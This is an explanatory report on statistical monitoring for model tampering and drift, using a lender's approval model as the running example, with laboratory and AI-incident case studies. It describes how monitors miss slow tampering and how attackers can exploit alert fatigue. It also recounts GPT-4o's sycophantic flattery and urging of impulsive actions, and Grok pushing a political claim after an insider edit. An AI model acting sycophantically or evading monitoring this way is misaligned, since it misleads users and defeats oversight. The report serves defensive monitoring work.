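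Testing the probabilities that an ordinary classifier gave to its ten classes usually worked best, with a separate KS test on each and an adjustment for running ten tests. This detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. A chi-squared test on only the classifier's final answers detected 22%, 46% and 57% from the same sample sizes. The lender can similarly test its scores or only its decisions. MMD on the same class probabilities detected 50% of shifts from 1,000 images, and the researchers did not run it on larger samples because of the computation it required.

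Shifts that affected few images were hard to detect. When only 10% of the images were altered, the best method detected 25% of shifts from 100 images and 66% from 10,000. It did better on adversarial images, detecting 43% and 90%, but those images weren't designed to evade the detector, and the researchers explicitly do not offer the method as a defence against worst-case attacks. Their tests also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, which were supposed to be alike. The difference was real but harmless, and didn't come from tampering. Many of the unusual examples were sixes drawn at a slightly different angle.

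### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

The employee who converts 25 rejections a day is invisible on any one day, but the excess persists while chance variation tends to cancel out. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, makes use of this. The lender would run it as follows:

1. Take the day's approvals and subtract the baseline of 1,500.
2. Subtract an allowance, usually half the change that the lender wants to find. For a change of 25, that is 12.5.
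3. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, here 162.

In standard deviations, the allowance is k = 12.5/32.4 = 0.386 and the limit is h = 162/32.4 = 5. With z as the day's deviation from the baseline in standard deviations, the formula is

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + z − k)

Five days with the employee at work might look like this:

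| Day | Approvals | Excess over 1,500 | Excess minus 12.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,508 | 8 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,561 | 61 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| 3 | 1,490 | −10 | −22.5 | 26 |
| 4 | 1,548 | 48 | 35.5 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 1,530 | 30 | 17.5 | 79 |

None of these days is two standard deviations above 1,500, but the total is already almost halfway to the limit. On days without tampering, the allowance lowers the total by 12.5 on average. With 25 false approvals a day, the total rises by 12.5 on average, so it takes about 162/12.5 ≈ 13 days to reach the limit.

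Siegmund's approximation gives the average time to an alarm more carefully, including the time to a false one:

ARL ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with b = h + 1.166

ARL stands for average run length, and Δ is the true shift in standard deviations minus k. With no tampering, Δ = −0.386 and the ARL is about 372 days, or roughly one false alarm a year. With 25 false approvals a day, Δ = 0.386 and the ARL is just under 13 days. By then the employee has approved about 325 people whom the model rejected. Lowering h to 4 would shorten the average detection time to about 10 days but cause a false alarm about every 164 days.

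This version detects only increases in approvals, so the lender would need a second running total to catch somebody who turns approvals into rejections. The lender should also keep the daily binomial test. If the employee turns 150 rejections a day into approvals, the daily test gives an alarm on the first day, but the CUSUM total averages 137.5 after one day and usually passes the threshold of 162 only on the second.

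The figure of one false alarm a year depends on an accurate baseline. If the lender estimates the 30% from just 30 days, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.12 points. If it is too low by that amount, the CUSUM adds the error every day and gives a false alarm about every 106 days. If the lender instead replaced the fixed 1,500 with a 30-day rolling average, the tampering would gradually raise the baseline, and the total would climb by only about 100 on average before it stopped rising. The lender would then often miss the employee altogether.

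### ADWIN and conformal martingales

CUSUM works best when the lender knows roughly what size of change to look for. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, does not need this. It keeps a window of recent outputs and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε, it reports a change and discards older outputs. A common version uses

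ε = √(2σ²L/m) + 2L/(3m), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and L = ln(2 ln(n)/δ)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of outputs in the two parts, n is their sum, σ² is the variance, and δ controls the false-alarm rate. After 100 honest days, with δ at the usual 0.002, the lender would need roughly seven weeks of data before the half-point rise exceeded ε. A CUSUM tuned for that rise takes 13 days. However, ADWIN would also pick up larger or smaller changes without any retuning.

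A conformal martingale treats monitoring as a series of bets. Each new output gets a p-value based on how its unusualness ranks against that of past outputs. If the outputs are exchangeable, as conformal prediction also assumes, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each output by a factor such as 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and one of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. The factor averages exactly 1 as long as nothing changes, so the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%.

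Repeating an ordinary 1% test every day will eventually produce a false alarm. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) shows that repeated testing can also produce misplaced confidence. In borderline cases, repeated use of ordinary confidence intervals led to a definite verdict in 63% of runs, but those verdicts were split almost evenly between the two possible answers. A martingale avoids the problem of repetition because it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, though genuine drift can still set it off. Weighted martingales are designed to separate some kinds of shift from others.

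### How the detectors compare in recent benchmarks

Researchers normally test these detectors on a stream of a model's errors, which requires knowing the right answer to every case. The lender doesn't learn whether people repay until months later, so it would have to run the detectors on approvals or scores instead. The published rankings are therefore only a rough guide for the lender.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten drift detectors with default settings on 16 datasets and found no overall winner. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms. CUSUM was among the fastest, while the Page-Hinkley test, a close relative, raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. Gradual changes were generally harder to detect.

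The ranking of the detectors also depended on which model produced the errors. In one comparison of three detectors, DDM, which detects a rise in the error rate, scored best with one kind of model and worst with another. The score combined detection delay, false alarms and missed changes.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets and tested 14 detectors, each on datasets that had not been used to tune it. Two less familiar methods, SEED and STEPD, did best overall. Both compare an older part of the stream with a newer one, as ADWIN does. Page-Hinkley was among the worst even after tuning, although it had scored respectably in the study by Iovine and colleagues. Since the two studies used different data, settings and scoring rules, a detector's rank in either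 is only a weak guide for a buyer.

Comparisons at equal false-alarm rates are more informative. Oda adjusted several detectors until they gave no false alarms on unchanged streams, then tested them on changed ones. When the boundary between two classes moved, Page-Hinkley missed every change and ADWIN missed 60%. Oda's own method had no misses or false alarms, but Oda ran the comparison, and it included only 40 runs. On sharp changes, the method needed at least 500 cases to detect the change, while a weighted conformal martingale sometimes needed fewer than 60.

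Outside such experiments, it is hard to know whether an alarm was right. Gower-Winter and colleagues warn against treating better accuracy after an alarm as proof that it was right, because retraining a model on fresh data often helps whether or not anything changed then. Tampering makes this harder. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) point out in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that standard detectors are designed on the assumption that every change comes from the data source itself, and cannot tell real drift from drift that an attacker has faked.

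### Testing segments

The lender may be able to detect the employee who converts 25 rejections a day in less than 13 days. Suppose all 25 fall in one segment, such as a branch that receives 100 applications a day and normally approves 30%. The expected count is 30 approvals, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 4.6. The branch now approves 55, about 5.5 standard deviations above the expected count, so the lender can detect the change on the first day. Across all 5,000 applications, the same 25 approvals amounted to 0.77 standard deviations.

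Checking segments can also reveal changes that cancel out in the total. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that two shifts in a population may offset each other and leave the average risk almost unchanged, so an analyst who looks only at the average will wrongly call the population stable. At the lender, an attacker might approve 60 people in group A whom the model rejected, and reject 60 in group B whom it approved. The total stays at 1,500, but group A has 660 approvals instead of 600 and group B has 840 instead of 900, each 2.7 standard deviations from its baseline. A chi-squared test on both groups together gives a result that chance would produce on about six days in 10,000.

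The same counts let the lender adjust its baseline when the mix of applicants changes:

expected approvals = Σ (applicants in the segment × the segment's baseline rate)

When group B grows to 52% of applicants, the expected number of approvals is 2,400 × 0.20 + 2,600 × 0.45 = 1,650, so a day with 1,650 approvals matches the expectation. This adjustment for the applicant mix works only for segments the lender records, and only if their baseline rates still hold.

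These comparisons depend on grouping the applications in the right way. If the lender groups them by branch but the employee handles cases from all 50 branches, each branch gains half an approval a day, or about 0.1 standard deviations. Grouping by the person who handled the case would expose the employee at once. If poisoned training data favours one employer, the useful grouping is by the employer named on the application. The lender rarely knows in advance which grouping will matter, and each additional one it tests adds another chance of a false alarm.

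## Why are most alarms false?

Suppose the lender tests 200 measures a day, such as the approval rate at each branch and the average loan for each type of customer. A test raises an alarm when its measure is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. With bell-shaped data, this happens by chance 0.27% of the time. The lender runs 200 × 365 = 73,000 tests a year, so it gets about 197 false alarms.

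Suppose also that somebody tampers with the model once a year, that the tampering shifts one measure on one day, and that the test catches it with probability 0.9. On average, 0.9 of the year's 198 alarms are then real, or about 0.45%. This share is the positive predictive value. Bayes' rule gives it for any check:

P(T|A) = P(T) × P(A|T) / [P(T) × P(A|T) + P(not T) × P(A|not T)]

T means that tampering has affected the tested measure that day, and A means that the test raises an alarm. The base rate P(T) is 1/73,000, the power P(A|T) is 0.9, and the false-alarm rate P(A|not T) is 0.0027. If the false-alarm rate were 1% instead, the lender would get 730 false alarms a year, and only 0.12% of its alarms would be real.

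Increasing the test's power hardly helps. A test that never missed tampering would raise the positive predictive value only from 0.45% to 0.50%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current value would raise it to 4.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 81,000.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for intruders in computer logs. He imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% are real. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector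 catches every intrusion.

The lender's 0.45% depends on guesses about how many real alarms a case of tampering sets off and how often tampering happens. If the tampering lasted 20 days and the test had a 0.9 chance of catching it each day, there would be about 18 real alarms, or 8% of the total. If tampering instead happened only once every ten years, about 0.05% of alarms would be real.

### Why the false-alarm rate is higher than planned

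An alarm counts as false here if nobody has tampered with anything. An alarm about the payroll feed that counts bonuses twice is false by this definition, even though it is useful to the lender. Genuine drift, legitimate changes and, when a language model runs behind an API, harmless changes of settings also cause false alarms. The 0.27% figure covers only chance variation, and it is correct only if the lender knows how large that variation is.

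The binomial standard deviation of 32.4 approvals a day is too small when similar applicants arrive in clumps. If such clumps make the underlying approval rate vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, or 40 approvals, the true standard deviation is √(32.4² + 40²) ≈ 51.5 approvals, because variances add. The lender's limits are still 97 approvals either side of 1,500, which is now only 1.9 standard deviations. Approvals fall outside these limits on 5.9% of days without tampering. If all 200 measures vary like this, the lender gets about 4,300 false alarms a year instead of 197.

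Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion. A larger sample makes false alarms more frequent. With 50,000 applications a day, the binomial standard deviation falls to about 0.2 points, so the lender would set its limits at about 0.6 points. The other 0.8 points of variation remain, so the lender would get an alarm on 46% of days without tampering.

With very large samples, checks also raise alarms about trivial differences, even without excess variation. At 500,000 applications a day, a change of 0.2 percentage points in the approval rate would exceed three standard deviations.

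Seasons and campaigns cause false alarms that recur every year. If the approval rate rises to 32% each December and the lender compares it with a baseline of 30%, the expected daily total is 3.1 binomial standard deviations above the baseline. This would raise an alarm on about 17 of the month's 31 days.

Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) describe this problem at Meta in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*. They built a system to check incoming data before the company's models retrain on it. Many earlier methods compare each day's data with the previous day's, or with a single average of the past. These methods can raise an alarm on Black Friday just because people click on more advertisements.

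Correlation between measures doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them arrive together. If the lender's 200 measures were independent, 42% of days would have at least one false alarm. If they formed 20 groups of ten measures that always moved together, only about 5% of days would have any, but each false alarm would come with nine others. Someone who saw ten alarms at once might count them as ten pieces of evidence when they are only one.

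### How often delta checks find a mix-up

Medical laboratories have used range and plausibility checks for decades, and they can often find out afterwards whether an alarm was right. According to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* (2020), two researchers proposed the delta check in 1974 to find blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. Like tampering, such a mix-up is rare and usually produces a result that is possible.

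Schifman, Talbert and Souers (2017), in *Delta check practices and outcomes*, collected 6,541 delta-check alerts from 49 laboratories. The alerts came from 4,505 rounds of testing, and the laboratories found mislabelled samples in 12 of them, or 0.3%. In about a third of the rounds, the patient's condition really had changed. The true number of mix-ups may be higher, because the laboratories took no action on some alerts. Lecture slides from ARUP, a laboratory organisation, cite older studies in which 0.4% to 6% of alerts revealed a specimen error.

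Delta checks did better at finding other problems. Schifman and colleagues' figures include 77 samples in which a substance interfered with the test, 62 contaminated samples and 51 with clots. Altogether, about 5% of the rounds had some kind of testing problem. The lender's alarms will probably also reveal broken data feeds more often than bribed employees.

The share of a test's alarms that are false depends on the base rate as well as on the test's accuracy. Farrell, Makuni and colleagues (2023), in *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection of Wrong Blood*, built a model to find mix-ups by comparing a patient's current and previous blood counts. On the *Clinical Chemistry* podcast that year, Farrell discussed the best model from earlier simulation studies, which caught 99% of mix-ups and passed 99% of correct samples. Half of the samples in those simulations were mix-ups, compared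 with about 0.03% in a real laboratory. At that rate, only 3% of that earlier model's alarms would be actual mix-ups.

The choice of base rate can therefore make a detector look much better than it is. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (2025) assumes that 0.5% of samples are mix-ups. At that rate, 33% of the alarms from Farrell's 99% test would be right. Experiments on tampering can mislead in the same way when the researchers alter half of the inputs.

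Better prevention also lowers the positive predictive value. The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* note that standard labelling and automation have made laboratory errors much rarer. If mix-ups fell to a tenth of Farrell's figure, only 0.3% of alarms from the 99% test would be correct. Likewise, a lender that lets fewer employees edit decisions should have less tampering, so a larger share of its alarms will be false.

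### What people do with false alarms

People soon stop responding to alarms that are usually false, which engineers call alert fatigue. Ford (2015), reporting on the delta-check study for *CAP Today*, writes that about a quarter of the rounds with an alert led to no evaluation. In a tenth of the laboratories, staff left almost 80% or more of these rounds uninvestigated. If the lender's staff investigated one alarm in five at random, a test with a power of 0.9 would lead them to the tampering only 18% of the time.

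Machine-learning teams behave similarly. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of 18 engineers, found that false alarms were their most common complaint about monitoring. One engineer admitted to ignoring most alerts and estimated that 90% "aren't immediate". Another engineer's company was building a second model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on that type before. Such a filter would help an attacker whose tampering set off a type of alert that everyone ignored.

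Shankar and colleagues report that engineers at Meta used to receive an alert when the share of filled-in values in a data field dropped by more than 30%. So many of these alerts were false alarms that the engineers silenced them. Some found that adjusting the thresholds by hand helped, but it took a lot of work and they eventually abandoned the method.

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later version of the interview study, reports that experienced engineers preferred to see all the alerts and filter them themselves. They could learn something about the system even from a false alarm if they knew its usual pattern. New team members found this much harder and dreaded their turns on call.

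More recent studies report the same complaints. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, some of whom described alert fatigue and trouble setting thresholds. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 15 of which raised poor alerts or thresholds as a problem. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use. Buyers will therefore seldom find a trustworthy false-alarm rate for a monitoring product. These studies concern alerts about data and performance, so they show how engineers treat false alarms but not how many alarms come from tampering.

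Attackers can exploit this fatigue. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should try to get past an alarm during business hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Someone who wanted to tamper with the lender's model might similarly wait until December.

### Correcting for many tests

The simplest remedy is to run fewer tests. With 50 measures instead of 200, the lender would get about 49 false alarms a year, but tampering in an unwatched segment may go unnoticed. Laboratories have some evidence on which tests to keep. Ford reports that investigations found a problem behind 14% of potassium alerts but only 2.5% of creatinine alerts. The Croatian recommendations are to use delta checks only for tests that doctors order often and whose results vary much less within one person than between people.

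A lender that wants to keep all 200 measures can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To have at most a 1% chance of any false alarm in a day, the lender sets the rate for each test to 0.01/200 = 0.00005. This widens the limits from 3 to about 4.06 standard deviations and results in about four false alarms a year.

The correction makes tampering harder to catch. Assuming binomial variation, the employee who turns 150 rejections a day into approvals has about a 95% chance of breaking the old limit on a given day, but only a 72% chance of breaking the new one. For the employee who converts 25, the chance falls from 1.3% to about 0.05%. The correction is also stricter than necessary when measures are correlated. If the 200 measures form 20 groups, and the measures within each group move together, dividing by 20 is enough.

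The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict when many measures change at once. It keeps the expected share of flags that are false at or below a chosen level q, if the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m measures and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Find the last position k at which the p-value is no larger than k × q/m.
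3. Flag the measures in positions 1 to k.

With m = 200 and q = 10%, the procedure flags a measure that stands out alone only if its p-value is 0.0005 or less. If an attack gives 20 measures p-values of 0.008, the procedure flags them all, because the limit at position 20 is 0.01. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would flag none of them.

On a day without tampering, every flag is false, and with independent tests there is a 10% chance of at least one. That makes about 36 days a year with only false flags, against at most one day with real tampering, so it doesn't follow that 90% of the year's flags are real. The procedure still meets its 10% limit because the limit applies to the false share of flags averaged over all days, and a day without flags counts as zero.

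### Using past variation and minimum effect sizes

To allow for overdispersion, the lender can base its limits on the standard deviation of its past daily totals. In the example with clumps of applicants, this is 51.5 approvals, which puts the limits 155 approvals from the baseline. If the totals are roughly bell-shaped, the false-alarm rate falls from 5.9% back to 0.27%. But the employee who adds 150 approvals now pushes the total past the limit on only 46% of days, down from 85% with the narrower limits.

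The lender can avoid some of that loss by forecasting each day's approvals from the weekday, the season and the mix of applicants, then setting limits from the forecast's errors, which should vary less than the totals. Shankar and colleagues took a related approach at Meta with GATE, a method that compares a new day's data with separate summaries of many earlier days and groups correlated data fields together. In a case study with Instagram data, GATE improved precision, the share of alarms that were right, by an average of 2.1 times over an earlier method. They counted an alarm as right if the model performed worse after retraining on the data, so the result doesn't show that GATE can recognise tampering.

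When the sample is very large, the lender can also require a minimum effect size, such as one percentage point, but this would hide small tampering. Over a month with 150,000 applications, the employee who converts 25 rejections a day into approvals raises the approval rate by half a point. The one-point minimum would prevent an alarm, even though the increase is 4.2 binomial standard deviations.

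### Two-stage alarms

In a two-stage alarm, the first alarm triggers a second test, and staff investigate only if that test also raises an alarm. If the lender repeats the test the next day and the two results are independent, the false-alarm rate for each measure is 0.0027², or about one false alarm every two years over all 200 measures. The power falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and about 60% of the alarms staff investigate are real.

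The lender also loses a day, and it misses any tampering that lasts only one day. More seriously, the results are seldom independent, because a campaign that raised approvals on Monday is often still running on Tuesday. If 30% of false alarms repeat the next day, 59 a year reach the staff and only 1.4% of the alarms are real. A second stage usually works better when it uses a different kind of evidence, such as the results of running logged applications through a trusted copy of the model.

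Farrell and colleagues tested a two-stage system in a public hospital for 22 weeks. Their model examined 38,187 blood counts that had already passed the laboratory's routine checks. Each week, the researchers took the five most suspicious samples and tested their blood groups and other inherited markers on the red cells. Of the 110 samples tested, 12 (10.9%) were mix-ups. The second test worked because it used information the model had not. Having people review the same numbers can reduce accuracy. Farrell said on the podcast that when laboratory staff reviewed the model's predictions in a simulation study, accuracy fell back to about what staff achieved alone.

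Laboratories can also count failed checks before acting on them. Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, propose raising an alarm when the share of recent patients who fail a delta check exceeds a threshold. One failure may just mean that a patient is ill, but many failures in different patients suggest a fault in the equipment. This method will miss an isolated mislabelled sample.

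### Setting the limit by cost

A low positive predictive value doesn't make a check worthless. If an investigation always stops the tampering and prevents the loss, it is worth carrying out when

positive predictive value × cost of a miss > cost of an investigation

If each investigation costs $500, the lender spends $99,000 a year investigating 198 alarms. If undetected tampering would cost $50,000, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.9 × $50,000 = $45,000, so investigating every alarm loses money. If it would cost $500,000, the check prevents an expected loss of $450,000, so investigating every alarm saves money even though more than 99% of them are false.

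The lender can also use these costs, which are the cost of investigating false alarms plus the expected loss from missing the tampering, to choose its limits. The table's assumptions are 200 measures a day, binomial variation, and one case a year of the employee adding 150 approvals on a single day.

| Limit, in standard deviations | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the tampering | Share of alarms that are real | Yearly cost if a miss costs $50,000 | Yearly cost if a miss costs $500,000 |
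|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 197 | 95% | 0.5% | $101,000 | $124,000 |
| 3.5 | 34 | 87% | 2.5% | $23,000 | $82,000 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 74% | 14% | $16,000 | $135,000 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 55% | 53% | $23,000 | $225,000 |

Of these four limits, 4 is the cheapest when a miss costs $50,000, and 3.5 is the cheapest when a miss costs $500,000. The limit of 4.5 has by far the best positive predictive value but isn't the cheapest in either case. The lender has to guess how often tampering happens, but the cheapest limit depends only on that frequency multiplied by the cost of a miss. A $500,000 loss once in ten years gives the same figures as a $50,000 loss every year.

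Farrell's team proposed two thresholds for similar reasons. The first suits transfusion departments, where a mix-up can kill. A little over 10% of its alarms are real. The second suits busy laboratories. It flags only four samples in 10,000, and 60% of its alarms are real, but it misses a quarter of the mix-ups the first finds. Farrell cautioned that both thresholds are based on little data.

The table leaves out alert fatigue, because it assumes that staff investigate the 197th false alarm as carefully as the first. Brendan Graham helped build a similar model at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. He says in Clinical Chemistry's *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood* (2025) that his clinical colleagues wanted about 20% of alerts to be real. He puts the rate of mix-ups at about 1 in 3,500. To meet the 20% target, even a model that caught every mix-up could raise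 only four false alarms for each real one, a false-alarm rate of about 0.11%. Graham says his team's model reached the target and missed very few mix-ups, but the mix-ups in that test were simulated.

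## Does the speed of a change show whether it was tampering?

Once the lender knows that a rise in approvals is more than chance, the easiest thing to check is how fast it happened. In joint guidance on AI data security issued in May 2025, the NSA, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their partners say that slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to come from an attempt to compromise the model. They reason that drift ordinarily begins with small losses of performance that grow if nobody corrects them, whereas attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and by a lot.

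The rule is worded only as "more likely", so a few counterexamples do not refute it. But it covers only drift and attacks, not authorised updates and faults, many of which also start at a single moment. It also does not define how fast a change must be to count as abrupt. One of the guidance's own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which happens suddenly, between one record and the next.

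Poisoned training data complicates the rule further. The guidance describes attackers who edit Wikipedia shortly before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, so that false text enters the copy developers download. It cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The edits are sudden, but no model's outputs change until a developer trains a new version on the snapshot and releases it. The outputs then change on the day of an authorised update, so the effect of the poisoning can look like a normal result of the update.

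### The shapes of drift

Korycki and Krawczyk define three speeds of drift. In their formulas, D₀ is the old distribution of cases, D₁ is the new one, and j is a case's position in the stream. The change starts at case t₁ and ends at case t₂, and α = (j − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁) is the fraction of the change completed so far.

| Shape | Distribution during the change | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
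| Sudden | D₀ before case t, D₁ from case t onwards | A competitor closes, and its customers apply from the next day |
| Incremental | (1 − α)D₀ + αD₁, passing through intermediate stages | Everybody's wages rise a little each week |
| Gradual | Each case comes from either D₀ or D₁, and D₁ becomes more frequent as α rises | Applicants from a new region make up a growing share |

If the chance of drawing from D₁ equals α, the last two formulas give the same probabilities for each case. For an approval rate that moves from 30% to 33%, both give 31.5% at the halfway point, so the daily totals could not be used to distinguish them. The phrase "slow and gradual" in the joint guidance covers both.

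How fast a change looks also depends on how the lender plots it. On a graph of the 30-day average, an overnight rise from 30% to 33% appears as a steady climb of 0.1 percentage points a day for a month. On a graph of monthly totals, a rise spread over three weeks can look like a jump. Chance variation can also hide a sudden start. The employee who converts 25 rejections a day begins on one morning, but the CUSUM test takes about 13 days to raise an alarm.

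### Four fast changes with different causes

In the spring of 2020, the share of hospital patients who set off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model more than doubled within weeks because the mix of patients had changed. This widely used commercial model warns staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 and lined up the weeks by the first COVID-19 case. In the week of the first case, 9% of patients set off an alert each day. Over the next four weeks, the share rose to 11%, 15%, 21% and 23%.

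Part of the rise came from a fall in the number of patients. Hospitals cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the daily number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, this fall alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. But alerts also increased by 43%, to 1,363 a day.

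Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that there were too many alerts, and the university paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation. Wong and colleagues mention no automatic check that caught the rise first. They linked it to the pandemic by comparing alerts with patient numbers and the dates of the first cases, but did not test whether the alerts were correct. Other evidence suggests that many of the new patients had sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of admissions with a positive test at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Genuine drift is therefore the best explanation. Someone who saw only monthly figures might have called the rise abrupt and, following the rule, suspected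 an attack.

The change to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, took effect within hours. Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began telling X users about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else (timing from Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a case in which a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

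Grok posted the replies publicly, so users and reporters could see them. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours, but that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The company then said that an unauthorised change to the bot's standing instructions, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI saying that its review process for such changes "was circumvented". Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an employee.

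By that account, which comes from xAI's own investigation, the change was tampering, and it fits the rule. But an authorised edit with the same wording would have changed the replies just as fast. xAI did not explain in these statements which existing monitoring had failed. Gonzales, writing for eWeek, reports that the company promised to publish the bot's instructions, review changes more strictly and monitor for anomalies around the clock.

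OpenAI made an authorised change with similarly rapid effects. On Thursday 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and finished the next day. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says the company withdrew the update after widespread reports of this behaviour. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

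OpenAI's tests before the release and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the trial users liked it. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the update to be subtle, so customers saw a sudden change in the model's answers with no explanation.

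Anthropic's faults show how several sudden changes can look like one slow decline. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some answers from its Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives this history:

| Fault | Start | Effect | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Fix first deployed on 4 September |
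| A wrong setting corrupted the choice of words | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| New code exposed an older bug in the software that prepares the model for its chips | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Reversed on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

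The first bug affected more requests after 29 August because engineers changed how they spread requests across the servers that day. If a misrouted request was ten percentage points more likely to get a bad answer, the overall share of bad answers would have risen by only 0.08 points at first, and by 1.6 points in the worst hour. Some users saw a much sharper change, because once one of their requests had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up requests usually went there too. The same fault could therefore look abrupt to one user and gradual to someone watching all the traffic.

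Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's server change. Users' examples of specific errors helped them tell the bugs apart. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

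The third bug was especially hard to date. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, and it happened to hide this bug too. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The errors therefore started suddenly, although the bug was months old. They also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

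In a 2026 demonstration by Eclypsium, researchers altered a model's weights in under a minute. This is another example of abrupt tampering, though it was a test and not an attack on real users. Together with the four cases, it shows that abrupt changes can have any of the four causes, but not how common each cause is. All four cases became public because nurses or users noticed something odd, and people are less likely to notice slow changes.

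### What researchers expect attackers to do

Researchers who study attacks on changing data often assume that the attacker wants to avoid attention, which is nearly the opposite of the joint guidance's assumption. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022), for example, describes a hypothetical attacker who controls some of the sensors in an industrial plant and shifts their readings slowly, so that neither the intrusion detector nor the drift detector raises an alarm. The paper also cites a real incident in which an intruder at a water treatment plant tried to change a value to a dangerous level. This incident is weaker evidence for slow attacks, because the paper does not say that the change was gradual.

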